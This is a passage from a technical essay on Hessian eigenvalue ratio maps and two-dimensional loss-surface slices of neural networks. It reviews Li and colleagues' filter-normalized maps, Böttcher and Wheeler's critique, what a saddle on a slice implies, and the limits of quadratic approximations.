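where d_{i,j} is the part of d that belongs to the j-th filter of layer i, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. In a fully connected layer, the weights that feed one neuron count as a filter. After this step, a filter with large trained weights moves a long way across the map, and a filter with small weights moves a short way. At α = 1 and β = 0, every filter has moved by its own length. If the grid runs from −1 to 1 in 51 steps per side, neighboring points differ by 4 percent of each filter's length.

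The rescaling matters because networks with very different weights can compute the same function. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the output unchanged. In the two-weight network, for example, (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give ab = 1. Adding 0.1 to both weights raises the loss to 0.022 at the first setting and to 0.52 at the second. If each weight is treated as a filter, filter normalization changes the direction (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) at the second setting. The output along the line is then (1 + α)² for both settings, so the two loss plots are identical.

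Li and colleagues tested the normalization on VGG-9, a nine-layer image classifier, trained with batches of 128 and of 8,192 images. When they plotted the loss along the line between the two solutions, the small-batch solution looked wider without weight decay, and the large-batch solution looked wider with it. But the small-batch solution had the lower test error in both cases (7.37 against 11.07 percent without weight decay, and 6.00 against 10.19 percent with it). When they used filter-normalized directions, the sharper-looking solution consistently had the higher test error. Normalizing whole layers was less reliable.

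This evidence concerns plots of the loss. On a map of r, filter normalization only sets the distance between measurements. It doesn't rescale the Hessian, whose eigenvalues still depend on the scale of the weights.

Normalization also cannot make a map meaningful at every distance from the trained network. Gabdullin (2024), in *Investigating generalization capabilities of neural networks*, plotted losses over coordinates from −20 to 20. The loss of ResNet18 exploded in evaluation mode under every normalization he tried, but it did not in training mode. A ratio map that extends too far could reflect this kind of breakdown.

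### The plane only chooses where to measure

The map has two dimensions, but the Hessian at each point covers all d weights. Its eigenvectors can point in any direction in weight space, usually almost entirely out of the plane. A ratio map therefore doesn't show the curvature of the plotted loss surface, which comes from a 2 × 2 matrix of second derivatives in α and β.

A one-dimensional map of the two-weight network shows this. The map follows the line through the solution (1, 1) in the direction (1, 1), which is already filter-normalized. Both weights have the same value s on this line, and the eigenvalues are 3s² − 1 and 1 − s².

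| s | Loss | Curvature along the line | λmax | λmin | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.281 | −0.25 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.096 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.25 | 0.158 | 3.69 | 3.69 | −0.56 | 0.15 |
| 1.5 | 0.781 | 5.75 | 5.75 | −1.25 | 0.22 |

Beyond s = 1, the loss along the line curves upward more and more strongly, so a plot of it would look convex. The ratio is still above zero because the surface curves downward at right angles to the line.

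The absolute value in r can make a convex point look less convex than a non-convex one. In the row for s = 0.75, both eigenvalues are positive, so the loss is convex around that point, yet r is 0.64, almost twice its value at s = 0.5, where the surface curves downward. Large networks seldom have a clearly positive λmin, so this mistake is less likely on their maps.

The map covers all directions at the points it visits, but it contains no measurements at points off the plane.

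### What a map costs

An illustrative map might have 51 × 51 grid points and use 50 Hessian-vector products for each end of the spectrum, for a total of 260,100 products over 2,601 points. Each product takes about as much computation as two gradients, by the operation counts given earlier. If each product uses the whole training set, the computation for the map equals about 520,200 gradient passes over the data. A 300-epoch training run makes 300 such passes, so the map takes about as much computation as 1,700 training runs.

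The loss plot takes far less computation than the ratio map because it needs only a forward pass at each point. Li and colleagues report that a 51 × 51 loss plot of ResNet-56 takes about an hour on a workstation with four GPUs. The ratio map needs about 400 times as many operations, which would take that workstation roughly 17 days.

Fifty products may also be too few for λmin. The previous section's estimate for ResNet-56 was about 430, and a single run of that length would also give λmax. A map with 430 products per point would take about as much compute as 7,500 training runs.

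Several changes can reduce the compute needed. An 11 × 11 grid with 100 products per point takes about as much compute as 80 training runs. Computing the products on a tenth of the images reduces that to 8, but introduces the sampling bias described earlier. Starting each Lanczos run from the eigenvectors found at a neighboring point may also help.

The grid points are independent, so many GPUs can share the work. *GradVis* (Chatzimichailidis, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2019), which presents a software package for studying loss surfaces, reports that about 97 percent of the work for a loss plot ran in parallel when each GPU took its own part of the grid. When the GPUs instead divided the data for each Hessian-vector product, only 37 percent ran in parallel, which limits the speedup to a factor of 1.6 with any number of GPUs. For a ratio map, it therefore makes sense to give each GPU its own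 grid points if the network fits on a single GPU.

### The maps of Li and colleagues

Li and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They used 20-, 56- and 110-layer ResNets, each with and without skip connections. They also trained wider ResNets and DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network with many skip connections.

The optimizer was stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, a batch size of 128 and weight decay of 0.0005. Training lasted 300 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epochs 150, 225 and 275, except that the deeper networks without skip connections needed a starting rate of 0.01. The paper gives results for ResNet-56 without skip connections at both rates:

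| Network | Skip connections | Starting rate | Training loss | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | yes | 0.1 | 0.017 | 7.37% |
| ResNet-20 | no | 0.1 | 0.025 | 8.18% |
| ResNet-56 | yes | 0.1 | 0.004 | 5.89% |
| ResNet-56 | no | 0.1 | 0.192 | 13.31% |
| ResNet-56 | no | 0.01 | 0.024 | 10.83% |
| ResNet-110 | yes | 0.1 | 0.002 | 5.79% |
| ResNet-110 | no | 0.01 | 0.258 | 16.44% |

In the loss plots, removing the skip connections made little difference at 20 layers. At 56 layers, removing them produced large non-convex regions where the downhill direction often didn't point toward the solution at the center. At 110 layers, the surface was even more irregular. With skip connections, the central basin had almost the same width and shape at 110 layers as at 20.

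The published paper contains ratio maps for three of these networks: ResNet-56 with skip connections, ResNet-56 without them, and DenseNet-121. The maps use the same solutions and random directions as the loss plots. Blue marks a ratio near zero, and yellow marks significant negative curvature.

The maps matched the plots of the loss surface. The negative eigenvalues were insignificant compared with the positive ones where the loss looked convex, and large where it looked chaotic. For DenseNet-121, they stayed below 1 percent of the size of the positive ones over a large region. Li and colleagues concluded that their plots had not missed any major non-convex features.

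That is good evidence against large hidden negative curvature at the points they measured. It doesn't show that the surface is convex there, because any negative λmin rules out convexity, however small the ratio. The ratio also isn't always below 1 percent for this architecture, since Böttcher and Wheeler's eigenvalues for their DenseNet-121 give 5.6 percent.

The two ResNet-56 maps also differ in how well their networks were trained. The loss plot without skip connections belongs to the network with a test error of 13.31 percent, whose training loss was 48 times that of the network with skip connections. Larger output errors give more weight to R, the part of the Hessian that can create negative eigenvalues, so some of the extra negative curvature near the center of the map could come from incomplete training and not directly from the missing connections. A map of the better-trained version,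 with a training loss of 0.024, would help separate the two explanations.

Li and colleagues omit much of what a reader needs to judge the maps' accuracy. They name the solver, implicitly restarted Lanczos, but don't give its tolerance, the number of Hessian-vector products or the residuals. They also don't state how many images they used for each product or whether batch normalization was in training or evaluation mode, and they give no error bars.

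They repeated some of their loss plots with new random directions. Ten one-dimensional plots for VGG-9 had very similar shapes, and several two-dimensional plots for ResNet-56 without skip connections differed in detail but were all chaotic. They report no repeats for the ratio maps. As an example of a basic check, *Marginals Before Conditionals* recomputes both eigenvalues with four batch sizes and four iteration counts, and finds that the standard deviation is less than 10 percent of the mean for λmax and less than 15 percent for λmin.

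The maps also combine two measurements into one color, so a point can turn yellow because λmin has become more negative or because λmax has shrunk. The second case appeared when Chatzimichailidis and colleagues measured Hessian spectra at 20 points on a straight line between two trained copies of LeNet, a small image classifier. Toward the middle of the line, most positive eigenvalues moved toward zero while the negative ones changed little. The ratio would rise there even though the surface did not curve downward any more strongly.

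A small λmax probably doesn't explain a high ratio at the center of the ResNet-56 maps, because *PyHessian* (2019), which introduced another package for Hessian measurements, found ResNet-56 sharper without skip connections than with them. Elsewhere on the maps, only separate plots of λmin and λmax could show whether a high ratio comes from a small λmax.

Anyone who wants to make those plots can start with trained versions of all three mapped networks, which are available for download on the code's PyPI page, *A library for computing loss landscapes for neural networks*.

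### Hessian eigenvalues and principal curvatures

Li and colleagues call the Hessian's eigenvalues the "principle curvatures" of the loss. The usual term is "principal curvatures", and these equal the eigenvalues only where the gradient is zero.

Principal curvatures describe the graph of the loss as a geometric surface. They measure how quickly the surface turns per unit of distance along the surface itself, while the Hessian measures how quickly the slope changes per unit of distance in weight space. On a steep slope, a small change in the weights covers a long distance along the surface, so the principal curvatures are smaller. They are the eigenvalues of

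(I + ggᵀ)⁻¹H / √(1 + ‖g‖²),

where g is the gradient and I is the identity matrix. If g = 0, this is just H.

The square root divides every curvature by the same number, so it cancels in the ratio. The factor (I + ggᵀ)⁻¹ does not, because it shrinks curvature along the gradient and leaves the perpendicular directions alone. For a Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and −1 along the two coordinate axes, the results are:

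| Gradient | Principal curvatures | Their ratio | Hessian ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 10 and −1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| (3, 0) | 0.32 and −0.32 | 1 | 0.1 |
| (0, 3) | 3.16 and −0.032 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

Multiplying H by the inverse of I + ggᵀ doesn't change how many eigenvalues are positive, negative or zero. This follows from Sylvester's law of inertia, because I + ggᵀ has only positive eigenvalues. Either set of eigenvalues therefore shows whether the surface curves downward in any direction at that point.

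The gradient is generally nonzero away from the center of a ratio map, so the difference between principal curvatures and Hessian eigenvalues affects nearly every point. Li and colleagues computed the Hessian's eigenvalues, which is the better choice because the ratio of principal curvatures changes when the loss is multiplied by a constant. With the gradient (3, 0), for example, dividing the loss by 10 would lower the principal curvature ratio from 1 to 0.109, while the Hessian ratio would stay at 0.1.

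### Later maps and measurements

Few researchers have repeated the full map. Rudolph, Sim and colleagues (2021) did in *ORQVIZ*, which adapts neural network plotting methods to quantum circuits with adjustable parameters. They trained a six-qubit circuit with 39 parameters to reproduce a probability distribution, using either 100 samples, 500 samples, or the true distribution. They then mapped the signed ratio λmin/λmax for each of the three resulting losses. For the map's axes, they used the two directions along which the training paths varied most, which accounted for about 86 percent of the variation, rather than random directions.

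Each map had a large region where the ratio was near zero, and Rudolph and colleagues describe this region as convex. Outside it, the ratio could quickly fall to about −1, meaning that downward and upward curvature were about equally strong. The maps also showed differences between the three losses that were hard to see in ordinary loss plots. Rudolph and colleagues call the technique "very resource intensive", even with only 39 parameters.

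Gabdullin found it unfortunate that a map requires eigenvalues at every point, and computed r at single points instead. His measurements help put the colors of a map in context. He compared randomly initialized networks with trained ones, usually on a single batch of images:

| Network | Random weights, training mode | Trained, training mode | Random weights, evaluation mode | Trained, evaluation mode |
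|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.88 | 0.0005 | 0.8 | 0.0003 |
| ResNet18 | 451 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| AlexNet | 1.0 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| MobileNet | 5.7 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| Vision transformer | 0.87 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 0.04 |

For the trained ResNet18, switching from evaluation to training mode raised the ratio tenfold. That is enough to change the impression a map gives, so it matters that Li and colleagues did not report which mode they used.

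The ratios for random weights also cast doubt on Li and colleagues' suggestion that training probably starts inside a nearly convex region. Their suggestion rests on the loss, which is usually below 2.5 at a random starting point, while the convex-looking basins extend up to losses of 4 or more. But a randomly initialized network doesn't lie on a random plane through a trained solution, and points with similar loss can have different curvature. In Gabdullin's measurements, negative curvature at random weights was about as strong as positive curvature, or stronger. He used different networks and mostly different data, so his results don't directly contradict the maps.

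Gabdullin (2025), in *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type*, tracked the signed ratio during training. For a ResNet20 and a vision transformer trained with common optimizers, the ratio stayed above −0.6, his threshold for a mainly positive spectrum. For a vision transformer trained with AdaHessian, which uses estimates of the Hessian's diagonal, it crossed the threshold between epochs 86 and 87. A ratio from a single checkpoint can therefore be unrepresentative of the rest of training.

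Gabdullin attributes the mainly negative spectra to optimizers that manipulate the gradients. But the Hessian depends only on the weights, the data and the loss, so an optimizer can change it only by reaching different weights. One publicly available vision transformer had a mainly negative spectrum and still reached 88 percent accuracy on ImageNet, so good performance apparently doesn't require a low ratio.

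For small networks, researchers can compute every eigenvalue directly. *Visualizing the Loss Landscapes of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) does this for networks of about 480 weights trained to solve a differential equation. Loss plots on random planes looked convex around the solutions. During training, the magnitude of λmin fell from somewhere between 10 and 100 to almost zero, while λmax rose. Both changes lower the ratio, and plotting λmin separately shows that the negative curvature itself shrank.

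Other work from 2026 uses parts of the method without mapping the ratio over a plane of weights:

- *A Geometric Perspective on Stabilizing Value Conflict Resolution* (2026) plots the loss along the top two Hessian eigenvectors. It reports λmax with a standard error over three subsets of the data, but its measure of curvature doesn't include λmin.
- *Curvature Residual Geometry in Bregman Regression* (2026) maps the average λmin of a regression loss with 30 parameters. The axes are a setting of the loss and the amount of noise in the data, and each grid point combines 200 random trials. It also reports how often λmin was negative, which never happened at the solutions found by optimization.
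- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tests convexity between the results of two random training updates from the same weights. It checks whether the loss at the midpoint is below the average loss at the two ends, as convexity requires.

The midpoint test needs only three loss evaluations per pair of updates. If e is the difference between the updates, the midpoint loss minus the average of the two endpoint losses is approximately −⅛eᵀHe, so the test measures curvature along e. This direction comes from updates that training produces, whereas λmin is the smallest curvature over all directions, including ones that training may never take.

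A ratio map of a large language model would take a lot of computation but is conceivable. Granziol and Juarev needed 5.2 seconds per product for a model with 32 billion weights on 16 GPUs. At that speed, the 260,100 products of the illustrative map would take about 16 days. But each product would cover only 72 sequences of text, few enough for sampling noise to distort λmin. Memory would be another obstacle, since 20 basis vectors in 32-bit numbers would take up about 2.6 terabytes.

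## What two-dimensional slices of the loss hide

A plot of the loss on a random slice, unlike a ratio map, shows the curvature only within that plane. In a large network, the curvature along a random direction is close to the average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a slice can look like a bowl even where the loss curves downward in many directions.

### Random directions measure the trace

Suppose the d entries of a direction η are independent standard Gaussian numbers, with mean 0 and variance 1. Its components along the eigenvectors of H, zᵢ = uᵢᵀη, are then also independent standard Gaussian numbers. The curvature along η is

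ηᵀHη = Σᵢ λᵢzᵢ².

Each zᵢ² is a chi-square variable with one degree of freedom, which has mean 1 and variance 2. The mean of the curvature is therefore the sum of the eigenvalues, which is the trace tr(H). The variance is 2‖H‖², where ‖H‖² is the sum of the squared eigenvalues.

For the two-weight network at (0.5, 0.5), the curvature along η is 0.75z₁² − 0.25z₂². Its mean is 0.5, and it is negative for one in three random directions. If the surface had another 98 directions with curvature 0.75, the mean would be 74, and z₂ would typically have to be more than 17 standard deviations from zero for the curvature along η to be negative. λmin would still be −0.25, but a random line would almost never show negative curvature.

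In ResNet-56, a random unit vector's squared component along any one eigenvector averages 1/855,770. The most negative eigenvalue, −16.4, therefore contributes only about −0.00002 to the average curvature along random directions. Small eigenvalues can matter more because there are so many of them. If all the eigenvalues except λmax = 5007.9 averaged −0.01, they would sum to about −8,600, and the average curvature would be negative.

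*The Goldilocks zone* compares curvature along random directions with curvature along eigenvectors. The mean is the same for both, but the variance is about d/2 times larger among the eigenvectors. A slight excess of positive eigenvalues can therefore make the curvature positive along almost every random direction. The paper found this in randomly initialized networks, where only a slim majority of eigenvalues were positive.

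The relevant quantity is

s = tr(H)/‖H‖.

The mean curvature along a random direction is s/√2 standard deviations above zero. At a common initialization, *The Goldilocks zone* reports s² of about 40, or s ≈ 6.3. In a network with 200,000 weights, the average eigenvalue needs to be only 1.4 percent of the root-mean-square eigenvalue to produce this value of s. Such a small imbalance would be hard to see in a plot of the spectrum, so it could exist even in the untrained networks that Gabdullin measured, whose spectra looked symmetric about zero.

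The curvature of the loss along a random line is effectively a noisy measurement of the Hessian's trace. Böttcher and Wheeler use this to estimate tr(H) without Hessian-vector products, by fitting a parabola to the loss at 50 points along each line. On two test functions, their estimates converged about as fast as Hutchinson's method, which averages zᵀHz over random vectors z.

This also limits what repeated plots can show. Li and colleagues made ten plots of VGG-9 along different random directions, and the shapes were similar. The relative spread in curvature between random directions is √2/s, so when s is large, the plots look similar whether or not the surface has hidden directions of negative curvature.

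Filter normalization changes the average. If a filter has k weights with combined length ‖θ_f‖, the normalized direction's entries for that filter have a mean square of ‖θ_f‖²/k. The mean curvature is then

Σ_f (‖θ_f‖²/k_f) tr(H_f),

where H_f is the block of the Hessian for filter f. This weighted trace gives more influence to filters with larger weights. According to the README of Li and colleagues' code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, the commands for random slices hold the biases fixed as well as the batch normalization parameters.

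### What a bend in a slice proves

On the slice L(θ* + αη + βδ), the second derivatives with respect to α and β form a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (A, B) and (B, C), where

A = ηᵀHη, B = ηᵀHδ and C = δᵀHδ.

The two eigenvalues of this matrix, κ₊ and κ₋, are the slice's highest and lowest curvatures. The slice shows a saddle if they have opposite signs.

If κ₋ is negative, the plane contains a direction q with qᵀHq = κ₋, so the full Hessian H has a negative eigenvalue. Its smallest eigenvalue satisfies λmin ≤ κ₋/‖q‖². The same argument applies at every point of the slice, with H evaluated at that point.

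A slice that looks convex doesn't prove that the full function is convex, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They interpret such a slice to mean that positive curvatures dominate, or more formally that the average Hessian eigenvalue is positive. This inference is reasonable when many slices agree, but a single slice doesn't prove it. If a large Hessian has equal numbers of eigenvalues +1 and −1, their average is zero, yet about 15 percent of random two-dimensional slices look like minima and another 15 percent like maxima.

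### The dispute over weighted averages

Li and colleagues state that the curvatures of a random slice are weighted averages of the full Hessian's eigenvalues, with chi-square variables as weights. Böttcher and Wheeler disagree, arguing that the slice curvatures are weighted averages of the Hessian's entries, not its eigenvalues, which are the roots of a polynomial of degree d. They keep this objection in the latest version of their paper (December 2023) and in a 2024 book chapter, *Statistical Mechanics and Artificial Neural Networks*.

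The algebra supports part of each position. Let (a₁, a₂) be a unit eigenvector of the 2 × 2 matrix, and let q = a₁η + a₂δ be the corresponding direction in weight space. The slice curvature is then

κ = qᵀHq = Σᵢ λᵢ(uᵢᵀq)².

Every weight (uᵢᵀq)² is zero or positive, so each slice curvature is a non-negative weighted sum of the eigenvalues. Böttcher and Wheeler are therefore wrong to deny this. The eigenvalues are indeed roots of a polynomial, but that doesn't prevent anyone from writing the curvature as a weighted sum of them. (It is strictly an average only after dividing by ‖q‖², because the weights add up to ‖q‖² instead of one.)

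Li and colleagues' error is in their description of the weights. It holds for one-dimensional plots, because the weights are independent chi-square variables when a direction, such as η, is chosen independently of H. In a two-dimensional plot, however, a₁ and a₂ depend on H. The direction for κ₊ curves upward most within the plane, so its weights favor the larger eigenvalues, while the weights for κ₋ favor the smaller ones.

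With 500 eigenvalues of +1 and 500 of −1, the two slice curvatures have means of about +40 and −40 under a Gaussian approximation, whereas plain chi-square weights would give both a mean of zero. For κ₊, the weights on the positive eigenvalues add up to about 520 on average, and those on the negative eigenvalues to about 480. Böttcher and Wheeler also found average slice curvatures of opposite signs in their simulations.

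The dispute doesn't affect what a slice can prove, because the weights are never negative.

### How often a random slice shows a saddle

Neither paper gives a formula for the chance that a random slice shows a saddle, but one follows from treating A, B and C as Gaussian:

1. A and C each have mean tr(H) and variance 2‖H‖². B has mean zero and variance ‖H‖². The three are uncorrelated.
2. The slice curvatures are M + W and M − W, where M = (A + C)/2 and W² = ((A − C)/2)² + B².
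3. Measured in units of ‖H‖, M has mean s and variance 1. Both (A − C)/2 and B have mean 0 and variance 1.
4. The slice shows a saddle when W is larger than |M|. For a given M, this has probability exp(−M²/2).
5. Averaging that probability over the Gaussian distribution of M gives

P(saddle) ≈ (1/√2) exp(−s²/4).

The chance is highest, at 71 percent, when the trace is zero. It falls to 26 percent at s = 2 and 1.3 percent at s = 4. At the initialization in *The Goldilocks zone*, with s² near 40, it is about 1 in 31,000, even though nearly half of the eigenvalues are negative.

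Böttcher and Wheeler provide a test of the formula. They define a loss with 2n + 1 weights,

L(θ) = ½θ₂ₙ₊₁ (θ₁² + … + θ_ñ² − θ²_(ñ+1) − … − θ²₂ₙ),

and examine the point where the last weight is 1 and the others are 0. The Hessian there has ñ eigenvalues of +1, 2n − ñ of −1, and a single zero. They drew 10,000 random slices for each of three cases:

| Eigenvalues of +1 | Eigenvalues of −1 | s | Saddles predicted | Saddles observed |
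|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0 | 71% | about 70% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 4.7 | 0.27% | about 0.5% |
| 800 | 200 | 19 | 6 × 10⁻³⁸% | about 0% |

The formula matches the first and last cases well, but predicts only about half the observed number of saddles in the second. The Gaussian approximation doesn't explain the gap, because the exact distribution for 1,000 positive and 800 negative eigenvalues also gives 0.27 percent. In 10,000 slices, that is about 27 expected saddles, with a standard deviation of 5, compared with 50 at the reported 0.5 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the reported figure is heavily rounded. At either rate, almost every slice looks like a minimum even though 800 directions curve downward.

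In the second case, n = 900. The first version of Böttcher and Wheeler's paper printed a Hessian with n negative entries instead of 2n − ñ, which gives 900 negative eigenvalues instead of 800. With 900, the formula would predict saddles in 19 percent of slices, far more than they saw. The latest version corrects the Hessian.

In the case with equal numbers, the first version gives a 25 percent chance that a slice doesn't show a saddle, and the latest gives about 30 percent. The lower figure came from wrongly treating κ₊ and κ₋ as independent. Both contain M, so they have the same sign when M is far enough above or below zero.

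Drawing more slices doesn't necessarily reveal the saddle either. If researchers average the 2 × 2 matrices over many slices, both diagonal entries approach tr(H) and the off-diagonal entries approach zero, so the average slice can never be a saddle. Averaging κ₊ and κ₋ separately does reveal the saddle when H has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues. But with 800 positive and 200 negative eigenvalues, both averages are positive, at about 640 and 560.

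A random slice of the loss can look flat even when the Hessian has large eigenvalues, because curvatures of opposite sign can cancel. Böttcher and Wheeler therefore advise against using the flatness of a random slice to judge how well a network will generalize. Such cancellation doesn't contradict the correlation that Li and colleagues found between sharper plots and higher test error.

### When a few eigenvalues dominate

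The Gaussian approximation relies on many eigenvalues contributing to the sum Σλᵢzᵢ², with none of them responsible for much of ‖H‖². When a few eigenvalues dominate, s no longer determines the chance of a saddle:

| Nonzero eigenvalues | s | Formula | True chance of a saddle |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, equal to 1 | 1 | 55% | 0% |
| 5007.9 and −16.4 | 0.997 | 55% | 100% |
| ten, all equal to 1 | 3.2 | 5.8% | 0% |

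In the first and last rows, H has no negative eigenvalues, so no slice can bend downward. In the second row, H has one positive and one negative eigenvalue. A random plane almost surely has some extent along both of their eigenvectors, so by Sylvester's law of inertia, the slice's matrix also has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

A trained classifier's Hessian has a few large eigenvalues above the bulk. If there are at least two, they usually give the slice upward curvature in both directions, and the slice shows a saddle only if the bulk contributes enough negative curvature to outweigh them in some direction. The formula can therefore predict far too many saddles for such a network. A better estimate would treat the large eigenvalues individually and apply the Gaussian approximation only to the bulk.

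### Trained networks on random and eigenvector slices

Böttcher and Wheeler used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images to plot the loss of trained ResNet-56 and DenseNet-121 networks on two-dimensional slices, first along filter-normalized random directions and then along the eigenvectors of λmax and λmin. They found these eigenvectors with the shift algorithm described earlier.

Both networks appeared to be at a minimum on the random slices but at a saddle on the eigenvector slices. For ResNet-56, the downward bend is clearest in an enlarged plot, because λmin is much smaller in magnitude than λmax. DenseNet-121's eigenvector slice contains a point with a lower training loss than the trained network.

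These results follow from the choice of directions. If η and δ are unit eigenvectors, B is zero and the slice's curvatures at the center are their two eigenvalues. A plane through the eigenvectors of λmax and λmin therefore shows a saddle whenever those eigenvalues have opposite signs. The plot is a useful display of negative curvature, but at the center it gives no information beyond the two eigenvalues.

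Many eigenvector plots instead use the two largest eigenvalues, including those made by Gabdullin's software and by one of the methods in *Evaluating Loss Landscapes from a Topology Perspective* (2024). If both eigenvalues are positive, the slice curves upward at its center, however negative λmin is. These planes show the directions in which the loss rises fastest, so they can't be used to check for hidden negative curvature.

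Averaging can also explain a result that Gabdullin found peculiar. A pretrained vision transformer had a large negative section in its Hessian spectrum, but its random slice showed no large negative curvature. A positive weighted trace would produce this result. The wide range of his plot could also have contributed, since the curvature at the center describes only a small part of the plot.

Random slices can hide directions of steep increase as well. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) searches for the step of a fixed length that raises a language model's loss most, and compares it with random steps of the same length. The loss rises little along most random directions but abruptly along the worst one, for every model and capability tested. The experiment measures the loss after a finite step, so it doesn't give λmax.

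Böttcher and Wheeler also measured the extreme eigenvalues of three other image classifiers. The table gives all five:

| Network | λmin | λmax | Eigenvalue ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | −16.4 | 5,007.9 | 0.33% |
| DenseNet-121 | −109.1 | 1,937.5 | 5.6% |
| ResNet-56 without skip connections | −39,308.9 | 50,064,044 | 0.08% |
| MobileNetV2 | −405.0 | 1,061,115 | 0.04% |
| GoogLeNet | −8,208.8 | 1,427,483 | 0.58% |

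The eigenvalues show that DenseNet-121's negative curvature is about 7 times larger than ResNet-56's, but the latest version of the paper describes it as about 7 times smaller.

Removing the skip connections from ResNet-56 made λmin about 2,400 times more negative and λmax about 10,000 times larger, so the ratio fell. This network has the same test error, 13.31 percent, as the one in Li and colleagues' loss plot, which suggests that they are the same trained network. If their ratio map used that network and comparable settings, its center should be blue, and any significant negative curvature should appear farther out.

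This λmin is less certain than the others. With such a large λmax, a relative tolerance of 10⁻³ in the shifted search would allow a residual of about 50,000, more than |λmin|. Böttcher and Wheeler don't report the tolerance they used.

### Two ratios for DenseNet-121

The ratio of 5.6 percent for DenseNet-121 seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' statement that its negative eigenvalues stay below 1 percent of the size of the positive ones. With λmax = 1937.5, a ratio below 1 percent would require λmin to be above −19.4, but Böttcher and Wheeler found −109.1. There are several possible reasons:

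- **Location.** Li and colleagues' statement covers a large region of the map, not necessarily all of it. Böttcher and Wheeler measured only the trained network at the center. Both could be right if the ratio is higher there.
- **Solver accuracy.** Stopping Lanczos iteration early could have made Li and colleagues' ratios too low, but it couldn't have made Böttcher and Wheeler's λmin too negative.
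- **Batch normalization.** Böttcher and Wheeler don't specify training or evaluation mode either, and the choice can matter as much as it did for Gabdullin's trained ResNet18.
- **Data.** Böttcher and Wheeler used all 50,000 training images for their loss plots, but they don't state how many they used for the Hessian-vector products. A subset would tend to make λmin more negative. Random cropping or flipping of the images would also change the Hessian.
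- **Parameters included.** One calculation may have left out biases and batch normalization parameters, as the random directions do. This can shrink both λmax and the magnitude of a negative λmin, so the ratio could move either way.
- **Different weights.** Böttcher and Wheeler state that Li and colleagues trained both the ResNet-56 and the DenseNet-121. However, their ResNet-56 has a test error of 6.34 percent, while Li and colleagues report 5.89 percent for theirs, so the two papers may not have used the same trained networks throughout.

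Recomputing both eigenvalues for the downloadable DenseNet-121 would distinguish between most of these explanations. The first run should use the full training set and all parameters, with the network in evaluation mode and the residual checked separately. Changing one setting at a time would then show which, if any, brings the ratio below 1 percent at the center.

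## How far from a point its curvature can be trusted

Even an exact λmin describes the loss only as far from a point as a quadratic approximation remains accurate, and that distance can be very short along the bottom eigenvector.

### The error of a quadratic

Along a unit direction v, the quadratic approximation to the loss is

q(t) = L(θ) + t gᵀv + ½t² vᵀHv.

It assumes that the curvature stays at vᵀHv. Suppose instead that the Hessian can change by up to M per unit of distance, so that M limits the third derivative of the loss (and no longer the eigenvalues). At distance s, the curvature can then differ from vᵀHv by up to Ms. Integrating twice gives

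|L(θ + tv) − q(t)| ≤ M|t|³/6.

*Krylov Cubic Regularized Newton* (2024) gives this bound for convex functions. *Cubic regularized subspace Newton for non-convex optimization* (2024) gives it without assuming convexity, so it also covers smooth network losses, but not those of ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at kinks.

The curvature along an eigenvector is guaranteed to keep its sign only up to a distance of |λ|/M. For ResNet-56, with extreme eigenvalues of 5007.9 and −16.4, this distance is about 305 times shorter for the negative eigenvalue than for the positive one. This factor is the inverse of the ratio |λ_min|/λ_max, so a small ratio means that the negative curvature is relatively weak and also that it may not extend very far. The distance is a worst case because M bounds how fast the Hessian changes in every direction, and the negative curvature may extend much farther.

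In the two-weight network, the curvature at (0.5, 0.5) is −0.25 along the diagonal where both weights grow, but it reaches zero at a distance of only 0.11 and is positive beyond that. At the solution (1, 1), a distance of 0.71 away, the quadratic fit from (0.5, 0.5) predicts a loss of −0.156, which is impossible for a squared error. The true loss there is zero.

### Between the points of a map

A ratio map has the same limitation at every grid point. Plotting software colors the whole plane, but the program computes the eigenvalues only at the grid points.

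In the two-weight network, the Hessian eigenvalues are 0.92 and 0.36 at both (−0.8, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.8), so the loss is convex around each point. But the saddle point at the origin is halfway between them, and λmin is negative along more than two thirds of the segment that joins them.

An eigenvalue can change by no more than the Hessian does, so λmin at a distance h from a grid point is within Mh of the measured value, where M is the Hessian's Lipschitz constant. Researchers seldom know M for a network, and a worst-case value would probably be too large to give a useful bound. They can instead check the grid by measuring λmin at extra points between some of the existing ones. Smoothly varying colors on the map are some evidence that the grid is fine enough, but they don't prove it.

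### Quadratic fits along the top and bottom eigenvectors

Alain and colleagues measured how far the quadratic approximation holds in an early, small-scale experiment. They trained the digit classifier described earlier, a LeNet with 3.3 million weights, on MNIST using RMSProp, which gives each weight its own step size.

They moved the weights along one eigenvector v at a time, to

θ − α(gᵀv)v,

and compared the true loss with the quadratic. This is the step that gradient descent with learning rate α would take if it could only move along v. The distance moved is |α gᵀv|, so the same α can mean different distances along different eigenvectors.

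Alain and colleagues plotted the results for training step 50 and saw similar behavior throughout training. Along the top eigenvector, the quadratic approximation overestimated the change in loss for large α but remained acceptable up to |α| = 1. Along the bottom eigenvector, it was reasonable for small α but quickly failed once |α| exceeded about 0.05. The optimizer's effective steps were much smaller than 0.1, and Alain and colleagues considered the approximation correct at that scale.

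A quadratic approximation with negative curvature must eventually fail, because it decreases without limit while the loss cannot go below zero. If the slope along v is zero, the approximation must fail beyond a distance of √(2L/|λ|). For a loss L of 0.01 and an eigenvalue λ of −16.4, this distance is 0.035. No such limit applies to a quadratic that curves upward.

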